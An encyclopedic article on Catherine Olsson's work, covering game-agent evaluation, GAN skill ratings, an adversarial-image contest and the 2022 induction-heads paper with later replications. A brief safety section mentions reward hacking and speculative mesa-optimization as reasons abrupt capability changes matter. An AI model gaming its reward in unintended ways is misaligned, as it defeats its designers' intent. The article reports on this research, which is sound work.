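# Catherine Olsson: induction heads and machine learning engineering as a way into AI safety

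## Catherine Olsson's career and early work on testing AI systems

Catherine Olsson is a machine learning engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Olsson is also the first author of "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022), a study of how language models use the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. Olsson previously worked at OpenAI and Google Brain, mostly on methods for measuring how capable or reliable a trained system is. Between Google Brain and Anthropic, Olsson awarded grants for AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

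### Career

Olsson double-majored in computer science and in brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then began a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University and left after three years with a master's degree. Olsson gave the fullest account of these years to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming?*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. In the spring of 2016, while considering leaving the PhD, Olsson wrote to ask about jobs at OpenAI to Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the company and a slight acquaintance who had also attended MIT. OpenAI was then very small and was hiring software engineers. It offered Olsson a trial, which involved spending afternoons and evenings writing a programming interface for one of the company's tools. The trial went well, and Olsson moved to San Francisco without a firm offer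 and joined OpenAI soon after.

By 2018 Olsson was a research software engineer at Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, on a team led by Ian Goodfellow. The team worked on adversarial machine learning, which covers both attacks that cause a trained model to make mistakes and training methods that set two models against each other. By July 2020 Olsson had moved to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization since renamed Coefficient Giving. A profile in the magazine of Olsson's old school, *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020), gives the job title as Senior Program Associate and describes the work as funding technical research on risks from advanced AI. In August 2022 The Gradient Podcast's *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (2022) introduced both guests as members of technical staff at Anthropic working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

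### Universe and the Dota 2 evaluation system

Olsson's first project at OpenAI was Universe, a platform for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behavior to collect more of it. Universe let researchers use any game that runs in a Docker container (a self-contained software package) as an environment. The team hoped a large supply of environments would speed up research, but researchers did not adopt the platform.

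Olsson described two problems with Universe to Wiblin and Harris. Its games ran only in real time, whereas much of the progress in reinforcement learning depended on running simulations faster than that. An agent learns by trial and error over many attempts, and each running copy of a real-time game provides only one hour of practice per hour. The environments were also of low quality, so researchers could not be sure what reward signal the agent was receiving. When an agent failed to learn, the fault might lie in the learning method or in the game's reward, and researchers at the time preferred a few environments they knew well. This is one engineer's view in hindsight, and Olsson gave no usage figures. Olsson still thought that something like Universe would be a useful target for research on agents that transfer skills between tasks, but that it had been the wrong next step for the field.

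Olsson then joined OpenAI's project on Dota 2, a computer game for two teams of five that demands teamwork and long-range strategy. The agents learned by self-play, meaning they played against copies of themselves. This makes progress hard to measure, because an agent playing its own copy wins about half its games whether it is a beginner or an expert. Olsson worked on the evaluation system that addressed this problem. The team saved versions of the agent throughout training, played earlier and later ones against each other, and tracked how the win rates changed. If later versions regularly beat earlier ones, the agent was improving.

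This measure is relative, so an agent's wins against its earlier versions do not show how well it would do against a strong human team or a style of play it did not encounter in training.

### Tournaments between image generators

At Google Brain, Olsson applied the same idea to programs that produce images. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018), Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues cite OpenAI's Dota 2 work as an earlier use of skill ratings for game-playing systems, and describe their study as the first to rate generative models this way.

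Their main subject was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained together. A generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures of house numbers. A discriminator is given both real and artificial samples and estimates whether each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish the two, and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator classifies its output as real. As in self-play, both sides improve at once, so how well one currently does against the other is a poor measure of the quality of the pictures.

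Olsson and colleagues therefore saved copies of both networks at many points in training and ran a tournament. In each match, one discriminator classified a batch of samples from one generator and a batch of real data. Every misclassified sample, of either kind, counted as a win for the generator. The real data were there for a reason: without them, a discriminator could earn a perfect record by labeling everything fake. If w(G, D) is the share of samples that discriminator D gets wrong against generator G, the generator's tournament win rate is the average over all n discriminators:

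W(G) = [w(G, D₁) + w(G, D₂) + … + w(G, Dₙ)] / n

A value of 0.5 in a single match means that the discriminator did no better than chance.

The win rate gives every match equal weight, even though beating a good discriminator is stronger evidence of skill than beating a bad one. The team therefore also used Glicko2, a rating system designed for human games such as chess. Glicko2 represents each player's skill as a bell curve, with a mean for the current best estimate and a standard deviation for the uncertainty, and updates both after each result according to the opponent's rating. The team switched off the feature that increases uncertainty about players who have not competed recently, because a saved network's skill does not change between matches.

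The first test used 20 saved copies of each network from a single training run on photographs of house numbers. Win rate and skill rating both rose over training, much like the classifier score, an established measure of whether a separate image classifier finds clear and varied categories in the samples. When the team then deleted all matches between copies from far-apart stages of training, the win rate stopped being informative, but the skill rating still tracked the improvement. Being able to skip matches saves computation, because the number of possible matches grows with the square of the number of saved copies.

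A more telling test used 70,000 hand-drawn pictures of apples. The established measures rely on a classifier trained on other images, in this case the house numbers, and it transferred badly. The classifier score was best for the generator's output before any training. Fréchet distance, which compares statistics of the classifier's internal features for real and generated images, did better but leveled off at step 1,300, while the drawings kept looking better and the skill rating kept rising. The team called this evidence preliminary; it comes from a single dataset, and they judged the drawings' quality by eye.

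The largest tournament compared six models that generated images of house numbers. The skill rating placed one GAN, which had used the digit labels in training, above the other models and slightly below real photographs. The classifier score ranked that GAN's output above the real photographs, which is hard to believe, and Fréchet distance ranked it behind two of the other models. The authors again preferred their own method's ranking, based on what they described as anecdotal judgment, and ran no study with independent human raters.

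The paper reports several weaknesses in the method. Ratings are meaningful only within one tournament, so adding a model to published results requires the original population of networks. A generator that repeatedly produces the same good picture can score well, because the discriminators classify samples one at a time. Discriminators also won't necessarily reject an image unlike anything in their training. Covering most or all of a house-number photograph with black rectangles lowered ratings only slightly more than lightening it did. In a toy problem that the generator mastered by step 8,000, discriminators from that point on could not usefully judge samples. Substituting discriminators from a GAN that had trained against ten past opponents fixed this, but someone first had to notice the odd pattern of results.

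### The bird-or-bicycle contest

A rating of this kind summarizes typical performance, but Olsson's other main project at Google Brain dealt with worst cases. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. Most research on adversarial examples allowed the attacker only tiny changes to each pixel of an existing picture. This restriction is convenient because imperceptible changes to a photograph of a bird don't alter what it shows, so nobody has to label it again.

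Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a paper with Olsson among its six authors, objected to this as a threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Real attackers need not keep to small changes. They can rotate an image, or simply try ordinary photographs until one fails, and a defense against small pixel changes gives no assurance against a small rotation. The paper also includes a counting argument. A grayscale image of 229 by 229 pixels, with 256 possible values per pixel, can take 256^(229²) forms. If an attacker may shift each pixel by up to 16 steps, roughly 32^(229²) images lie within reach of any one test picture. Even with 40,152 test pictures, the share of all images that such research covers is at most

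40,152 × 32^(229²) / 256^(229²)

The paper gives the result as about 1 in 10^4,494, but the formula gives about 1 in 10^47,354. This error doesn't affect the argument. However, nearly all possible images are meaningless noise, so the argument is weaker than the number suggests, and the rotation example is better evidence.

In the 2018 interview, Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that anyone was very unlikely to defeat a deployed system by altering every pixel slightly, but that this older problem was still valuable as a simplified setting for working out definitions and methods. Olsson also said the errors these changes caused showed that classifiers were not learning the concepts people hoped they would.

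In September 2018, Brown and Olsson announced a public contest in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. Defenders would submit programs that label a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. Attackers would submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models. The organizers chose a task that people find trivial so that nobody could blame failures on the difficulty of the question. They ruled out paintings, toys and ambiguous images, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and required the object to fill at least half the picture. At least three human judges would check each submission.

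Under the rules that Brown and colleagues proposed, a program would lose if it made one confident mistake, meaning it gave an image one label when all the judges gave the other. It could abstain on an attacker's image without penalty. To stop anyone from winning with a program that always abstained, the organizers required each entry to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. Attackers would receive the program's full code and its trained network, so a defense could not rely on secrecy. The first defense to survive 90 days would take half the prize pool, whose size the organizers had not fixed, and attackers would take the other half.

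Before opening the contest they ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One tried many shifts and rotations of each image. SPSA estimated which small pixel changes would most increase the model's error, and the boundary attack used only the model's final answers to search for a small change that would flip the label. The contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results, which count only the 80% of images on which a model was most confident:

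| Defense | Submitted by | Date | Unaltered images | Shifts and rotations | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | Google Brain | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | Google Brain | October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
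| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ResNet is a standard design for image-recognition networks, and ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. The first row supports the paper's complaint about narrow tests, since the same network that handled most rotations failed on nearly every image altered by SPSA. Within fifteen months the best entry had a perfect score. Uesato, one of its two authors, had also helped develop the SPSA attack.

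Brown and colleagues had explained in advance that a perfect score on the warm-up would fall well short of the contest's goal, because defenses can be tailored to fixed attacks. Their paper gives an example a few lines long that stops both pixel-based attacks by adding random noise to the image and rounding the model's output to 0 or 1, without making the underlying network any more reliable. Only the second phase, in which people could invent new attacks on each defense, would have tested the claim of "no confident mistakes," but it appears never to have opened. The repository still describes the organizers as checking the December 2019 entry and preparing to launch that phase. The *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* entry in Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, lists the code under Open Philanthropy's account, with the last change in September 2020.

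### Language model terms

At Anthropic, Olsson worked on language models. A language model processes and predicts text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its behavior depends on its weights, the many numbers that are adjusted during training and ordinarily stay fixed afterward.

Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Some parts of a layer process each token's list separately. Other parts, called attention heads, move information between tokens. An earlier word can affect the prediction at a later one only through these heads.

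An attention head works in three steps. From the list for the current token it computes a query, and from the list for each token up to and including that one it computes a key and a value; all of these are shorter lists of numbers. It then compares the query with every key to get a score for each token, and converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weightings that add up to one:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …]

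Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weighting, adds up the results, and passes the sum on to the current token's list. If one earlier token has a weighting near one, the head in effect copies information from that token alone. The queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, and the values determine what the head copies. A layer contains several heads, each with its own weights, so they can pick up different patterns.

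Training reduces the loss, a measure of prediction error. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers average this over many tokens and measure it in nats. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on it, and at a probability of one tenth the loss is 2.30 nats. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A drop of only 0.1 nats in the average loss means that the model typically gives the correct token about 10% more probability than before.

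## How induction heads work and what the 2022 paper showed

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. Chris Olah, one of Olsson's colleagues at Anthropic, discovered these heads, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) explained how they work in very small models.

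Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Olah and Olsson developed the framework in that paper through a year of conversations and experiments. According to the contributions statement, Olsson carefully characterized dozens of neurons and attention heads, and this work shaped the group's ideas about what different parts of a model do. Olah and Nanda analyzed the small models, building on earlier experiments, many of which Elhage and Olsson had run. Elhage and Olsson also built an internal website where the team could edit a text and inspect the model's activations and attention patterns.

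### The two-step circuit

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and only attention heads. They left out MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token's list of numbers separately, because they had made little progress in understanding them. This is a large omission, since MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, one of the team's test passages, mentions "Mr and Mrs Dursley" and several sentences later begins a sentence with "Mrs Dursley." Suppose that a two-layer model has just reached the second "Mrs," and for simplicity treat "Dursley" as a single token. The circuit then works as follows:

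1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. At the first "Dursley," it copies information about "Mrs" into the list for "Dursley."
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, the second "Mrs." It computes its keys from the information that the previous-token head has added. The key at "Dursley" therefore encodes "Mrs," matches the query and gets a high score. The head copies information from "Dursley," which makes "Dursley" a more likely next token.

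If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

One layer is not enough because its heads compute queries and keys from the tokens alone. Let tᵢ be the current token, tⱼ an earlier one, q and k the query and key, and the dot the operation that compares them. Leaving aside information about position, the score for the earlier token is

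one-layer head: sⱼ = q(tᵢ) · k(tⱼ)

induction head: sⱼ = q(tᵢ) · k(tⱼ₋₁)

A head in a one-layer model gives "Dursley" the same score whether the word before it was "Mrs" or "the." It can still copy "Dursley" from earlier in the text if the model has learned in training that "Dursley" often follows "Mrs." Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model did a good deal of this copying. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make the mismatched "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

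An induction head needs no learned pairings, so it should work even on nonsense. The team tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right tokens. They later found a software bug and corrected one diagram, which then showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit was therefore somewhat more complex than the two steps above.

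Predictions from this rule can be wrong, because the text may not repeat itself. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the same paragraph. Before "Mrs Potter" first appears, "Mrs" occurs twice, both times followed by "Dursley." Once a model has formed induction heads, its loss on the first token of "Potter" is higher than before, because it predicts the "D" that begins "Dursley." Over the same period of training, it gets much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys," which occurs several times.

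### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much of a model's in-context learning comes from induction heads. Researchers often use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a user shows the model a few worked examples of a task, such as English phrases with their French translations, and the model completes the next one. The term can also mean any use of earlier text to predict later text better. Tokens late in a document are on average easier to predict than early ones because the model has more preceding text to use.

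The team chose the broader meaning, which does not depend on which tasks someone picks. They acknowledged that it does not isolate particular abilities. A model's loss can fall late in a novel just because the characters' names recur, so a finding about this measure may not hold for few-shot learning.

They ran each model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and calculated

in-context learning score = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

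The paper gives the subtraction in both orders. In the order used here, a higher score is better. The two positions were somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to similar results.

### The phase change

The score jumped during training, whereas most measures of a model's ability climb gradually. It was under 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, and stayed there. Olsson and her coauthors call this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. For the small models they also give an earlier range, about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

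On average (using the geometric mean), a model with a score of 0.4 nats assigns the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Before the phase change, the ratio was at most about 1.16 (e^0.15).

The final score was nearly the same in models with 13 million and 13 billion parameters. Large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, which the score does not measure. The authors could not explain why the later improvement was so constant across model sizes. They suggested that the same improvement is harder for a large model, since its predictions at token 50 are already better.

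Induction heads appeared during the same window. To detect them, the team generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and measured how much of each head's attention went to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. They also checked whether the head raised the probability of the token it attended to. They counted a head as an induction head if it did both, whatever else it might do on ordinary text.

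Two other changes coincided with these. The loss curve had a visible bump where loss briefly fell unusually fast. The team also recorded each model's losses on 10,000 individual tokens throughout training and reduced these records to a two-dimensional path, which turned sharply in the same window. One-layer models were the exception throughout, as they formed no induction heads and their scores never rose much.

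The team observed this pattern across 34 models, so coincidence is unlikely. But the pattern doesn't establish that induction heads caused the rise in the score, since some third development could have produced both. The authors mention that models might learn at this point to combine the work of different layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results. They also warn that a constant score could hide later changes in how a model achieves it.

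The timing is less precise for large models. The team saved 200 copies of each small model during training but only 14 or 15 of each large one, at intervals that doubled. In four of the six large models, the copies nearest the phase change were saved at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. The team trained each model once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. Small models trained only on books went through the same change, which rules out a quirk of the original dataset. A scheduled change in the training settings is also an unlikely cause. However, the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the weights, finished its initial ramp-up at 1.5 billion tokens in the small models, within their range for the phase change.

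### Experiments on small models

To go beyond observation, the team changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. An ordinary induction head needs an earlier layer because its keys must carry information about the preceding token. In a "smeared key" model, every head mixes the preceding token's key into the current one:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + [1 − σ(α)] kⱼ₋₁

Here the model learns a separate number α for each head, and σ converts it to a proportion between 0 and 1. The head is an ordinary one when the proportion is near 1, and matches on the preceding token, as an induction head does, when it is near 0.

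If induction heads drive the jump in the score, a one-layer model with smeared keys should also show the jump. It did, while an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys did not. In two-layer models, smeared keys made the jump come earlier. The authors describe induction heads as the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning. The one-layer result also counts against the idea that the jump comes from a general ability to combine layers. But the paper presents smeared-key models with only one or two layers, and larger models might have other mechanisms as well.

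The authors considered ablation their strongest evidence. They removed one head at a time by setting its output to zero, then measured the change in the score, repeating this more than 50,000 times across the heads of the small models and their saved copies. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score. The authors think this is because damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more for earlier text to contribute.

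In the main version of this test, the team held all attention patterns fixed at their original values. Removing a previous-token head therefore did not change where the induction head attended, so the test did not measure the previous-token head's role in the circuit. Removing heads one at a time can also understate their importance if two heads do the same job. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because an MLP may depend on a head in ways that have little to do with the head's own contribution. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect from removing the others, and the team did not know why.

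The team could also draw evidence from the weights. In attention-only models, researchers can multiply out the weights along each path from input to prediction. For an attention head, this can produce a table showing how attending to each token changes the probability of every possible next token. The diagonal entries show each token's effect on its own probability, and in a copying head they are mostly positive. A similar table shows whether the head's queries match keys that encode the same token. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues had studied, all the induction heads passed both tests.

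A head that works this way ought to help more as a text gets longer, because there are more earlier cases to match. This is good evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but it does not establish how much. For two-layer attention-only models, the authors could also argue that there was no plausible alternative. The only other candidates were simple copying heads, and one-layer models have those too but don't show the jump in the score. The authors' methods could not analyze the weights of models with MLPs. They had also seen signs that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, forms induction heads in a different way, in which the head finds the position of the earlier match and moves one token forward.

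### The case for large models

The team ran no ablations on their six full-scale models, which had between 4 and 40 layers. The computation needed for a full set of ablations grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much.

Olsson and her colleagues looked for induction heads that do more than copy. Such a head could match tokens that are similar in meaning, then predict something similar to what followed. In the largest model, they found a head in layer 7 that helped to translate between English, French and German. As the model worked through a sentence in one language, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, even when the word order differed. On random tokens, it attended to the right places (0.85 out of a maximum of 1) but had only a weak direct copying effect (0.20 on a scale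 from −1 to 1). The researchers guessed that later layers process its output further.

Another head handled an artificial task that Olah had designed. Each line paired a month or a color with an animal or a fruit and ended in a number for the type of pair:

| Pair | Label |
|---|---|
| month and animal | 0 |
| month and fruit | 1 |
| color and animal | 2 |
| color and fruit | 3 |

To predict the label for "January bird," for example, the head attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish" rather than "grey bird," which shares a word but belongs to another type. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to lines of the correct type, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly over the four types. The paper places this head in layer 8 in one passage and in layer 26 in another.

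These cases make it plausible that induction heads account for a lot of what large models do with earlier text. But the team picked them by hand and did not remove either head to see whether translation or labeling got worse. The remaining argument is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. Both go through the same phase change, with similar scores before and after it, and both form induction heads. If the mechanism were different in large models, one might expect some sign of this in the measurements. The authors advised caution here, since large models often behave in ways small ones do not.

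They graded each argument for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation during training | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablation | strong, causal | medium, causal | none |
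| Translation and pattern matching | none | none | plausibility |
| Reverse engineering | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| Extrapolation | none | none | analogy |
| Overall | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Olsson and her colleagues rated the evidence for the more modest claim, that induction heads contribute something, as strong and causal for both kinds of small model and as medium for large ones. The table's overall grade for large models looks generous, because only the observational argument reaches "medium" there, and it relies on the models with the fewest saved copies.

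The rival explanation that the authors found most compelling also concerns large models. An induction head builds on the output of an earlier head, and large models have room for many other such combinations. If all of these form during the phase change, then above some size the others could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. The observations would be the same in either case. Ablations on large models could help separate the two explanations, and later researchers ran such tests.

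### Who did what

According to the contributions statement, Olsson did most of the research, with Olah as her mentor. She led data collection and analysis throughout, including many rounds of experiments that did not make it into the paper. Olah first saw the bump in a two-layer model's loss curve and connected it to in-context learning. Elhage trained the attention-only and smeared-key models and analyzed the smeared-key results. Olsson, Olah and Elhage drafted the text, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested organizing it as a series of separate arguments.

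### Abrupt change and safety

The authors had two reasons to think the work mattered for safety. In-context learning means that a model's behavior can change during use while its weights stay fixed, so developers may find it hard to predict what a model will do after a long input. Some safety researchers had also speculated that models might develop an internal process that optimizes for an objective of its own, known as mesa-optimization. Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of this. The main mechanism they found in small models was matching and copying, which is much simpler.

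Their other reason was that the change was sudden. Some abilities, such as adding numbers with several digits, appear abruptly as models grow or train longer, and a dangerous behavior could do the same. They cited earlier evidence that this can happen with reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. They hoped that studying one abrupt change closely would help them understand others, and believed this was the first one in machine learning that anyone had explained through a model's internal mechanism. However, they worked out the explanation only after Olah had noticed the bump.

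*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the same year that Olsson co-authored with many others, argues that overall loss falls predictably as developers use more data, parameters and computing power, but that developers cannot predict from this which specific abilities a larger model will have. They may therefore discover harmful abilities only after building the model. The formation of induction heads is unusual because it affects so many predictions that it shows up in the overall loss curve.

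## What later experiments found about induction heads

Olsson and colleagues could not say whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, because they had not removed any heads from their full-scale models. Other researchers have since removed heads from models with up to 20 billion parameters. Their results confirm that induction heads help models use repetition in a text. For few-shot learning, however, another kind of head matters more in the best-controlled tests.

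### Early replications

Two outside researchers checked the basic findings before publication, and their comments appeared with the 2022 paper. Adam Scherlis reported on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, with very small, two-layer attention-only transformers. The group found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. To test this simple description, they replaced each head's attention with an idealized pattern and measured how much this recovered of the loss caused by removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. The induction heads also matched on the last two tokens instead of one, and adding this to the rule recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's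 effect unexplained.

Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the paper's behavioral test to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. He found candidate induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. In a layer 21 head of the largest GPT-2, for example, almost every token in the second copy of a repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it in the first. Both comments show that induction heads form outside Anthropic's models, but neither measured how much in-context learning depends on them.

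### Removing heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot learning directly in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head on repeated random tokens, then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with its average over unrelated text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

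In one task, the model saw four-letter sequences labeled "Foo" if they alternated two letters, as in "X H X H," and "Bar" if they were random. Another task used the same labels to distinguish a fruit paired with an animal from a piece of furniture paired with a profession. The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 50%.

| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
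|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Letters, InternLM | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama judged whether a sentence was subjective, removing 1% of its heads cut this improvement by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. In a sentiment task, removing the induction heads made the model do worse with examples than without.

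In another experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. When they did this to 1% of heads, Llama's accuracy on the letter task fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as when they removed those heads. They concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning, but noted that such experiments cannot show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

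### Function-vector heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) presented a different account of few-shot learning. It identified heads whose summed outputs form a compact representation of a task, called a function vector. Inserting the vector for antonyms, for instance, can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them.

To find these function-vector heads, researchers first average a head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, insert the average, and see whether the model recovers:

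function-vector score = probability of the correct answer with the average inserted − probability without it

A high score means that the head conveys which task to perform, rather than which token to copy.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by each score had no heads in common, and in the others the two groups overlapped by 5–15%. Function-vector heads still typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the scores were correlated. An experiment that removes induction heads may therefore also remove heads that contribute to function vectors.

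To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it much more, and the gap grew with model size. Function-vector heads also mattered more than induction heads when the two groups could overlap. The effects were similar only in the smallest model.

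The result changed with the in-context learning score from the 2022 paper. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this score more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper therefore comes from using "in-context learning" in two senses.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues confirmed this split in the newest test, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026). They trained three models in the 3-billion-parameter class on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard transformer, another began with few layers and gained more by duplicating them during training, and the last reused a block of layers twice each time it ran. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did,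 and the reverse was true for the in-context learning score.

Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens after removing 9% of the heads. The damage from removing induction heads grew as the text went on, while the damage from removing function-vector heads soon leveled off. In the standard model, removing function-vector heads did more damage even late in the text. The in-context learning score largely doesn't show this, because damage common to early and late positions cancels out. In the other two models, induction heads eventually became more important for late tokens. The relative importance of the two kinds of heads depends partly on the architecture, but their ranking for few-shot learning was the same in every model.

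Crosbie and Shutova did not separate the two types of head, so the large effects they found may be partly due to function-vector work by some of the heads they removed. Their blocking experiment does not rule this out, because it blocked attention to the answers in the examples, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that the heads with the greatest effect on a task attend mainly to those same positions. Crosbie and Shutova's tasks also favored copying, since the labels "Foo" and "Bar" were already in the prompt, whereas a task such as naming a country's capital usually needs an answer that is not.

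Function-vector heads are also a mixed group. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of the candidate heads in three models from the public Pythia family work against the correct answer. Removing a whole group of these heads therefore measures only their combined effect.

### Copying meanings as well as words

The best defense of the original claim is that these experiments removed too narrow a set of heads. The standard test uses repeated random tokens, so it measures only exact matching and could miss heads that match by meaning. Olsson and colleagues thought induction heads in large models might match this way.

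Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads of this kind in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for heads that copy a whole word even when the model splits it into several tokens, as in "w," "ax," "wing." They transferred a head's output from a prompt where the word had appeared earlier to one where it had not, and checked whether this made the word's second token more likely. If it did, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They called heads that copy whole words concept induction heads, to distinguish them from token induction heads, which copy one token at a time.

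Token and concept induction heads supported different tasks. Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense after the team removed its token induction heads, but it could still translate lists of words. Removing concept induction heads impaired translating and finding synonyms and antonyms, but not exact copying. Without its top 32 token induction heads, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. After the same removal, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form. The results for token induction heads in Pythia were less clear.

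Concept induction heads also differed from function-vector heads. When the team transferred the outputs of concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7B tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. When they transferred the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the output language changed but the meaning stayed the same. Translation seems to need both groups, with concept induction heads supplying the meaning and function-vector heads supplying the target language. The groups overlap, however, since the strongest concept induction head in each Llama model was also its strongest function-vector head.

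These findings support the idea that models copy meanings, but they fit less well with the suggestion that the same heads copy both tokens and meanings, as the 2022 paper's translation head seemed to. Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the heads that were best at each. Some concept heads in one model, OLMo-2-7B, had been good at copying single tokens earlier in training, so the two types may share an origin.

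*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, presents a tool for examining attention heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a much more capable model than those in the 2022 paper. One head matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam," it attends to the line break that followed "dream" and makes another line break more likely. The matching is loose, but the head then copies just as an ordinary induction head does. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle." The team also revisited a head that helps to answer multiple-choice questions and found that it more generally copies content the model has marked as relevant.

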